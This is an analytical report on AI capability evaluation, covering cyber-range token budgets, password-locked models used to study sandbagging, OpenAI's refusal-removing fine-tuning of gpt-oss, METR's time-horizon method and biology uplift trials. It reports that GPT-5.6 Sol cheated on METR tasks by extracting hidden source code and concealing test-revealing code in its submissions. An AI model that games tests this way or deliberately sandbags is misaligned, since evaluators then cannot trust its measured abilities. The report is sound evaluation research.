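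GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the budget used for AISI's cyber trend. With the smaller budget, the range would probably have shown no progress from Sol to either Astra model.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large difference between Sol and Astra. On FrontierCyber, a suite built from real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither model came close to solving everything, so this comparison shows the size of the improvement better than a move from complete failure to complete success would.

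### Cost, feedback and the choice of budget

Two models can cost very different amounts to run on the same token budget. A run of 100 million tokens on one of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. In AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download, did about as well on the ranges as Opus 4.5. An attacker who chose GLM-5.2 over Opus 4.5 would therefore get similar results for about half the money, but comparing the models at matched token budgets doesn't show this difference.

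Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes.

If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50. With a very small token budget this figure is high, because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows and the model has enough tokens to finish, then rises when most of the runs still going have gone wrong and extra tokens only prolong them. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks.

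The lowest point on that curve is the budget at which an attacker gets the most successes for their money. An attacker who needs to break into one specific system may be willing to spend far more, and an evaluator who stops at that budget would underestimate the threat. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, so a criminal group could easily afford a single long attempt. The expense falls mainly on evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks several times for each model.

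McFadyen and her colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators publish scores over a wide range of budgets and compare generations over the same range. The low end shows what someone with little money could do, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. AISI now tests at several budgets. It is working on a "minimum informative budget", beyond which more tokens don't help a model solve new tasks, and on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

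Equal token budgets do not guarantee equally good elicitation. McFadyen's team used one simple scaffold throughout. On CORE-Bench, described in the previous section, changing the scaffold reversed the ranking of two Opus models. AISI's trend understates progress, even at 50 million tokens, if better scaffolds help newer models more, and overstates it if they mainly help older ones.

The protocol also told models in the cyber tests whether they had succeeded. An intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but someone planning a laboratory procedure often can't tell whether it will work without carrying it out. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work and little where feedback is weak or absent, so there is no good reason to expect the steeper cyber trend to hold in biology.

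## Fine-tuning experiments and models with a known hidden ability

Re-testing a model can show that an earlier test understated its ability, but not how much the new test still understates it. If a better scaffold raises a score from 40% to 60%, the highest score the model could reach might be 61% or 95%. Evaluators don't know that maximum for an ordinary model, so they can't measure the remaining elicitation gap.

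Researchers get round this by training models whose ceiling they do know. They hide an ability behind a password, then try to bring it out without using the password. The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (score with the password − locked score).

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

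### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. For programming problems, they locked a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to perform like Pythia-1B, which is about a seventh of its size.

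They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that asks for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies part of the ability. Researchers also use locked models to stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, though *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that locked models' abilities may be easier to elicit than those of models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning.

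Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to four kinds of task, without the password. On programming, mathematics and explaining faults in code, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

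The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models often stayed far below their ceiling regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used fine-tuning on examples from an earlier Claude. The problem could grow with each generation, because the best available examples for a new frontier model may come from weaker models or from people it outperforms. Evaluators would then underestimate the newest models' capabilities the most, and published scores would rise more slowly than capability.

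Reinforcement learning needs a way to check answers but no examples. It recovered most of the hidden ability on programming and fault-finding. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model almost never produced a correct answer for the training to reward. Evaluators could have the same problem on the hardest hacking tasks, where a model may never capture a flag.

### Comparing methods in *The Elicitation Game*

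Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Activation steering changes the numbers a model computes internally as it answers, without changing its weights.

The experiments used password-locked models and circuit-broken models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which builds both kinds for its own experiments, explains that a password lock trains only the model's answers. Circuit breaking also trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is missing, on the assumption that this makes the ability harder to recover.

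*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results. Prompting and fine-tuning both brought out hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Steering failed, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning. Capture-the-flag challenges also require the model to write code and commands, so an evaluator who relies on prompts may miss more of a model's ability in cybersecurity than on a multiple-choice virology test.

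The conclusion about steering no longer holds for multiple-choice questions. Earlier methods pushed a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. Le and colleagues instead set it to the value it has when the model is unlocked, which recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. In three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44%.

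However, they took the unlocked value from runs that included the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* points out that an evaluator who has the password doesn't need elicitation. Ordinary models also have no password. Le and colleagues say that a few honest examples could supply the value instead, which would make the method more useful in practice.

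The method was less successful on code. It worked on three models specialised for programming, but the researchers had locked these themselves rather than using the ones from *The Elicitation Game*. It was unreliable on a general-purpose model and failed on circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning therefore still has the best record on code.

### How closely a lock resembles a failed elicitation

When an evaluator fails to bring out an ordinary model's ability, the cause is usually more complicated than a password lock. The model may misunderstand its tools, lose track of a long task or need to combine skills it rarely uses together. A password lock can be a single learned rule to answer well when the password is present and badly when it is absent, and fine-tuning may only have to switch off that rule.

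Greenblatt and colleagues recognise this problem. On most tasks, the strong answers that a locked model learned to imitate came from a model they had trained specifically for that task, so good answers were probably easier to elicit than they would be from an ordinary model. They consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate ones.

They also tested whether adding the locks late in training had made them fragile. They trained small models to apply sequences of simple functions, locking some from the start and others only after they had learned the task. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small. These models had only 18 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

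Other evidence suggests that behaviours added by fine-tuning are often fragile. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that training on harmless, unrelated data can erase most behaviours that researchers have trained into test models. If the behaviour that hides an ability is this easy to remove, recovering the ability is little evidence that the elicitation method is strong.

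An elicitation method's failure on a locked model is more informative than its success. If it can't recover an ability known to be there, it can't establish that an ordinary model lacks one. Full recovery is weaker evidence that the method works, because the test may be easy. Locked models also contain only abilities that a prompt could bring out, so they can't show how much a scaffold, a new tool or heavy training would add.

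### Improving a hacking agent for less than $36

With real models, researchers can measure how much ability further training adds, but not how much remains hidden. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with eight hours on one H100 data-centre chip, or the equivalent, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could use feedback from the tasks but not a stronger model or outside help.

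The study tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 36 test tasks from InterCode-CTF. The agent solved 58% of them on a single attempt. The best method improved this score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above about 81%, a rise of at least 23 percentage points.

The best results also count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, while the 58% score allows only one attempt. Extra attempts alone could produce much of the gain. If the agent had a 58% chance on every task, two attempts would raise its score to 82%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the agent would need more than two attempts to reach 82%, but the comparison still mixes a better agent with a more generous scoring rule. An attacker could use the extra attempts on a copy of a program, but perhaps not on a login page that locks after a few failures.

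The largest gain came from having the model revise its instructions after each failed attempt, not from fine-tuning. To fine-tune the model, Wei and colleagues trained it on 33 of its own successful runs from a set of 54 tasks separate from the test tasks. After five passes through these runs, the model scored higher than the original on the test tasks at every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, its solutions were less varied, so it benefited less from repeated attempts.

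Because the experiment used only one model, it can't show whether a newer one would gain more or less from the same $36.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried a much more expensive form of elicitation before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version would miss what a determined attacker could train it to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They used reinforcement learning to make one version that almost never refused, one that was better at hacking, and one that was better at biology and had web browsing. The biology training also taught the model not to refuse.

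The table compares the fine-tuned versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold in both areas.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on biology knowledge | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
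| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| SecureBio's four biology tests, on average | About equal | 3–5 points above DeepSeek with browsing |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

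OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it compared a strongly elicited model with more weakly elicited ones. Fine-tuning would probably have raised the other models' scores too, which makes the conclusion more convincing on tests where gpt-oss matched them. The extra training may explain some of gpt-oss's lead on the tests where it scored higher, but even the original gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models on the troubleshooting test.

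Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and browsing. On the long-answer test, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The model remained below the expert baseline at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

The fine-tuned model's hacking scores barely changed. It did slightly better on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Other methods, such as training on a stronger model's successful runs or choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points. The original model had never refused these tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

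Many of the remaining failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues think further training helped so little because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for general work as an agent. If that also holds for newer models, evaluators who skip fine-tuning miss less than they once did, and more of the rise in hacking scores reflects the released models themselves. But gpt-oss dates from August 2025, and OpenAI's training set for hacking was fairly small and its scaffolds simple. A direct test would give successive generations the same fine-tuning, and no experiment described here does that.

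### Telling elicitation from new learning

Under the first section's convention, any training the evaluator adds counts as elicitation. But with enough training, an evaluator could teach a model something it could not do before. In that case, the higher score would not show that the earlier test had missed anything.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines training as eliciting a capability if it only increases the reliability of behaviour the model could already produce, and as creating one if it leads to behaviour the model previously couldn't produce. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do both, so the type of training doesn't determine which has happened.

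Evaluators can check this by giving the original model many attempts at the tasks that only the fine-tuned version solved. If it sometimes succeeds, the training probably made an existing ability more reliable. Wei and colleagues trained their agent only on solutions it had found itself, which also suggests that the ability already existed. The check needs a limit on attempts, because even random typing would eventually produce a flag. OpenAI estimated that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts per task, and it's debatable whether a model that needs so many already has the ability.

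Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model takes from its training examples. The less it needs, the more likely it is that the ability was already there. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the number of bits needed to encode each correct answer given the model's predictions. A confident correct prediction costs few bits and a surprise costs many:

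EDL is the total bits for the *n* training answers, each counted before the model trains on it, minus *n* times the average bits per new answer after training.

Suppose a model starts out guessing on four-option questions, with a loss of 2 bits per answer, and training lowers the loss to 0.2 bits. If one example is enough, only the first answer has the higher loss, so the EDL is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 bits. If the model guesses through 1,000 examples before it learns the task, the EDL is 1,800 bits. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but in the first the model almost certainly had the ability already.

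As the training set grows, EDL per example falls from the start in elicitation, because later examples add little, but in teaching it can rise at first, because the model has to train on many parts of the task before it can handle new questions. Learning the required answer format can make this difference harder to see, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself.

They report that experiments on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters support these predictions. When they taught a model multiplication in one notation before testing it in another, the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, finds that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen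 parameters recovered up to half of a performance gap. Because that few parameters can hold very little new knowledge, most of the recovered ability must already have been in the model.

EDL depends on the training method as well as the model, so evaluators would have to keep the method fixed when comparing generations. Donoway and colleagues have developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, so researchers could apply it to the hacking agent that Wei and colleagues trained on its own successful runs, but not yet to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

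## How task sets and scoring rules change METR's trend

Evaluators can change a model's published score by replacing some of the tasks, fitting a different curve to the results or scoring the same runs by another rule, even if the model and its tools stay the same. METR's time horizon is a good example for studying how much these choices matter, because METR has measured successive models going back to GPT-2 and has published its data, code and several checks of its own method.

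### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR uses the results to judge, among other things, whether a model could automate AI research.

METR pays skilled professionals to do each task against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. A model then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time:

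*p*(*t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. Solving for a chance of 80% gives the other horizon that METR reports:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and METR's published figures imply a *β* of about 0.6. Its 80% horizon is therefore 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. On the same curve, the model has a 37% chance of completing a task that takes a person 30 hours.

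One of the paper's main authors explains in a note for METR that a time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, but on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

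According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first tries each model on a small, separate set of tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes spurious failures. The series therefore compares models after METR has tried to get the best out of each, whereas AISI's cyber horizons compare them under one fixed protocol. If METR has become better at this work over the years, some of the rise comes from elicitation, and re-analysing the finished runs can't remove that part. METR found no significant gain from using Claude Code or Codex instead, which suggests that its recent scaffolds are not far behind commercial ones.

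### The January 2026 task suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others. The tasks it dropped or changed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals for the revised suite.

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | Change |
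|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR's revised task suite raised Opus 4.5's time horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a small change relative to its uncertainty interval. But the revision also steepened the trend, because it lowered the estimates for the oldest models and raised those for the newest. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold (5.7 doublings) on the original suite and 91-fold (6.5 doublings) on the revised one.

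With METR's new tasks, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. The estimate since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old values. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, so another reasonable selection could have given yet another doubling time.

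This was not a change of analysis alone. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed, and ran the models again. For o3 it published all four combinations, again in minutes:

| | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

The revised tasks raised o3's horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 17% on the original tasks and raised it by 3% on the revised ones. Some of this is random variation between runs, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on the original tasks in Vivaria, and METR suspects that its older scaffold elicited slightly better performance from them. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270 when only the software changed, so the revised tasks raised it by more than its published gain.

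### Refitting the same runs

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting without running any model again. The fitting software had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. Flattening a curve moves the point where it crosses 50% further away from most of the tasks. Strong models cross 50% at task lengths longer than most in the set, and weak models at shorter ones, so the mistake had put the crossing too high for strong models and too low for weak ones.

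Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on early models. A 20% reduction equals about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The January figures above predate the correction.

A METR researcher then checked how much other modelling choices would change the results, in an analysis published by METR. One problem is that the logistic curve gives models almost no chance of failing very short tasks. Models do occasionally fail them, and the fitting procedure accounts for this by flattening the whole curve. When the researcher altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

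Other reasonable curves put recent models' 50% horizons up to 35% lower and their 80% horizons up to twice as high. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same *β*.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, also used a common *β*, but they dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fall in that range, so METR's chart probably exaggerates how much ability those models gained compared with later ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

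The human times are uncertain too. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Some tasks probably rank among the longest because their times were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25–40% under METR's usual curve but barely changes the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The error therefore makes recent progress look faster than it was, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

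An error that changes all task times by the same factor does not affect the doubling time in METR's trend. If every task really took people twice as long, every horizon would simply double. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found this pattern in METR's data. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and allowing for failed human attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

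METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but the data did not allow a test of this. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and the chart understates growth.

### Models at the edge of the suite

Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on five of the 31 tasks that last at least 8 hours and estimated how long the others take. Opus 4.6's fitted chance of success falls only from 56% at 8 hours to 37% at 30 hours, so its results on a handful of tasks determine its time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If its success rate at 12 hours were 5 percentage points higher and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would be about 17 hours.

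METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but she treats the result as evidence of faster progress than she had forecast. METR's February 2026 progress report already described the revised suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that passed every task would have no finite horizon, because moving the curve further right would always improve the fit.

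Critics object that the intervals are too wide to separate models that programmers find obviously different, such as the original GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later. They also point out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 had their horizons.

METR staff accept that the suite has too few long tasks, but say that most of the width of the error bars comes from uncertainty about which tasks to include, which is largely shared by all the models. An unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon, so two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better. They also say that good tasks take a lot of work to make. Collecting an incomplete set of human completion times took several researcher-years. One of the paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR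 paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that METR made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable.

The reply is convincing for models well inside the suite's range, and the intervals for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are far from overlapping. It is less useful for judging a single release. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend improvement based on a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes. That interval spans 2.2 doublings, more than six months of progress at the 89-day rate, so a model well above or below the trend could have received the same description.

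METR has since added harder tasks. It published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended.

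Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but open-ended tasks also change what the score measures. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when someone grades their work as a whole than when a program checks it. The older series uses only tasks that a program can check, which are also the easiest kind to train models on. Its doubling time may not hold for work that also requires judgement, such as research or planning a serious attack.

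### Three scores for one set of runs

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed details of the tests it had to pass.

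The horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the 89-day rate. The gap is so large because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that most affect the horizon estimate.

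None of the three rules measures what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks by permitted means. Counting them as successes credits Sol with software skills when it instead showed skill at finding flaws in a test, which matters in hacking but isn't what these tasks are designed to measure. Discarding them leaves only the tasks on which Sol didn't cheat, which may be the ones it found easier.

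METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. We would therefore learn more from new runs with clearer instructions than from scoring the old runs a fourth way.

METR concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for judging a model's risk. But if METR uses the trend to decide roughly how capable a model is, that model is not independent evidence that the trend has continued.

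Undetected cheating also affects the series. METR checks for cheating with language models, keyword searches and human reviewers, and an attempt that gets past all of them counts as a success. If newer models cheat more often or hide it better, undetected cheating would raise their horizons.

### Broken tests and leaked answers

Faults in a benchmark can lower scores, as when broken tests reject correct solutions, or raise them, as when models have seen the problems in training. OpenAI's 2026 audits of the software-repair benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro concern both kinds of fault.

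Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, 20 of which have tests that reject every correct answer. An older model can solve 30% of the problems and a newer one 80%, and the broken tests are spread evenly. The models would score 24% and 64%, so the benchmark would show a rise of 40 points instead of 50, and no later model could score above 80% by answering correctly. Broken tests shrink a rise rather than create one, but repairing them between two releases can inflate the rise if the new model's score is compared with the old model's uncorrected one. On CORE-Bench, corrections of this kind added 17 points to a single model's score.

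Leaked answers can raise scores even when models have not become more capable. Suppose two models can each solve 40% of the problems, but the newer one has also memorised the answers to half of them. It gets all of those right and 40% of the others, so it scores 70%. Newer models are more likely to have seen the answers because their training data is more recent. Leaked answers can also combine with faulty tests. If a test requires a detail that the instructions never mention, a model that remembers the official fix may pass while a more skilful one fails.

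METR guards against leaks by keeping about 85% of its tasks private. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a model's 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had always failed.

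Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Unlike the InterCode-CTF check, METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised RE-Bench. The model also does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so its results are probably genuine, but they still show that a model with one strong speciality can gain hours of measured horizon from a few tasks that happen to suit it.

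### What could produce a rise by itself

An error can create a rise across generations only if it favours newer models by a large enough margin. METR's faulty penalty, the shape of its curve and its overestimated long tasks all raised the latest 50% horizons more than the early ones. But these errors are small compared with the growth in the measured horizon between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, from 3.5 minutes to about 12 hours, or 7.7 doublings.

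METR's lowest combined estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is 5 hours 9 minutes. It leaves out the public tasks, corrects for noise in the human times and uses a different curve. These changes remove 1.2 of the 7.7 doublings since GPT-4, but the estimate is still 88 times GPT-4's horizon. METR has not adjusted GPT-4's figure in the same way. The choice of tasks and curve changes how fast the horizon appears to have grown, but no adjustment METR has reported comes close to eliminating the growth.

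Leaked answers and unpunished cheating are different, because either could make a newer model score higher than an equally able older one. Private tasks and manual checks make this an unlikely explanation for the rise in METR's series up to Opus 4.6. For later models, the scoring rule can determine whether there is a rise at all. Under METR's standard rule, Sol's 11.3 hours is slightly below the 12 hours that Opus 4.6 reached four months earlier, so the chart would show no progress. If METR counted cheating as success, the same runs would show a rise of more than 20-fold.

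## Trials in which people use the models

In the tests described so far, evaluators or researchers decided what to ask the model and how to run it. A novice planning an attack would have to do this alone, and might ask poor questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. In a trial with people, the participants do the elicitation themselves, so the result depends both on what the model can do and on how much of that they get from it.

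### Uplift and the control group

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. To measure it, researchers usually assign participants at random to two groups. One group can use models and the internet, and the control group can use only the internet:

uplift = success rate with models − success rate with the internet alone.

Some studies divide the two rates instead. If models raise the success rate from 5% to 10%, the uplift is 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 2.

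The control group matters because much of the information a model can provide is also on the web. A model that can reproduce a published laboratory protocol will do well on a benchmark, but it adds little for someone who could have found the protocol with a search engine.

A new model can also beat its predecessor on a benchmark without giving people more uplift. Benchmark writers, often experts, state their questions clearly, whereas a novice whose cells keep dying has to work out what to ask. If most novices fail at an early step, better advice about a later one won't help them. Uplift can rise with no change in the model if people get better at using it.

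### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory, which the researchers describe as the largest and longest of its kind. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

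The control group of 76 people could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone first trained for four hours in using language models. Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the staff who checked the results did not know which group a sample came from.

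The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The results for individual tasks were:

| Task | Difference with models | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | +4.2 points | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
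| Growing cells | +13.6 points | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | −2.8 points | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing the virus | +6.3 points | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | +3.8 points | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in success rates was statistically significant, but Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having made several comparisons.

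After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly lower success rate.

People with models also got further through the procedures, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who fails an early step also counts as failing the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist.

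### Novices on computer-based tasks

Models of the same period scored high on biology benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models went from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it on most public multiple-choice tests. On VCT, a virology test that Anthropic also uses, the leading reasoning model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

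*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on benchmark problems like these, some with models and some with only the internet. The models were from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5. That ratio is easier to compare with the 1.4 from the laboratory than the study's headline figure of 4.16, which is a ratio of odds. On VCT, novices scored 0.277 with models and 0.051 without them, while experts scored 0.222.

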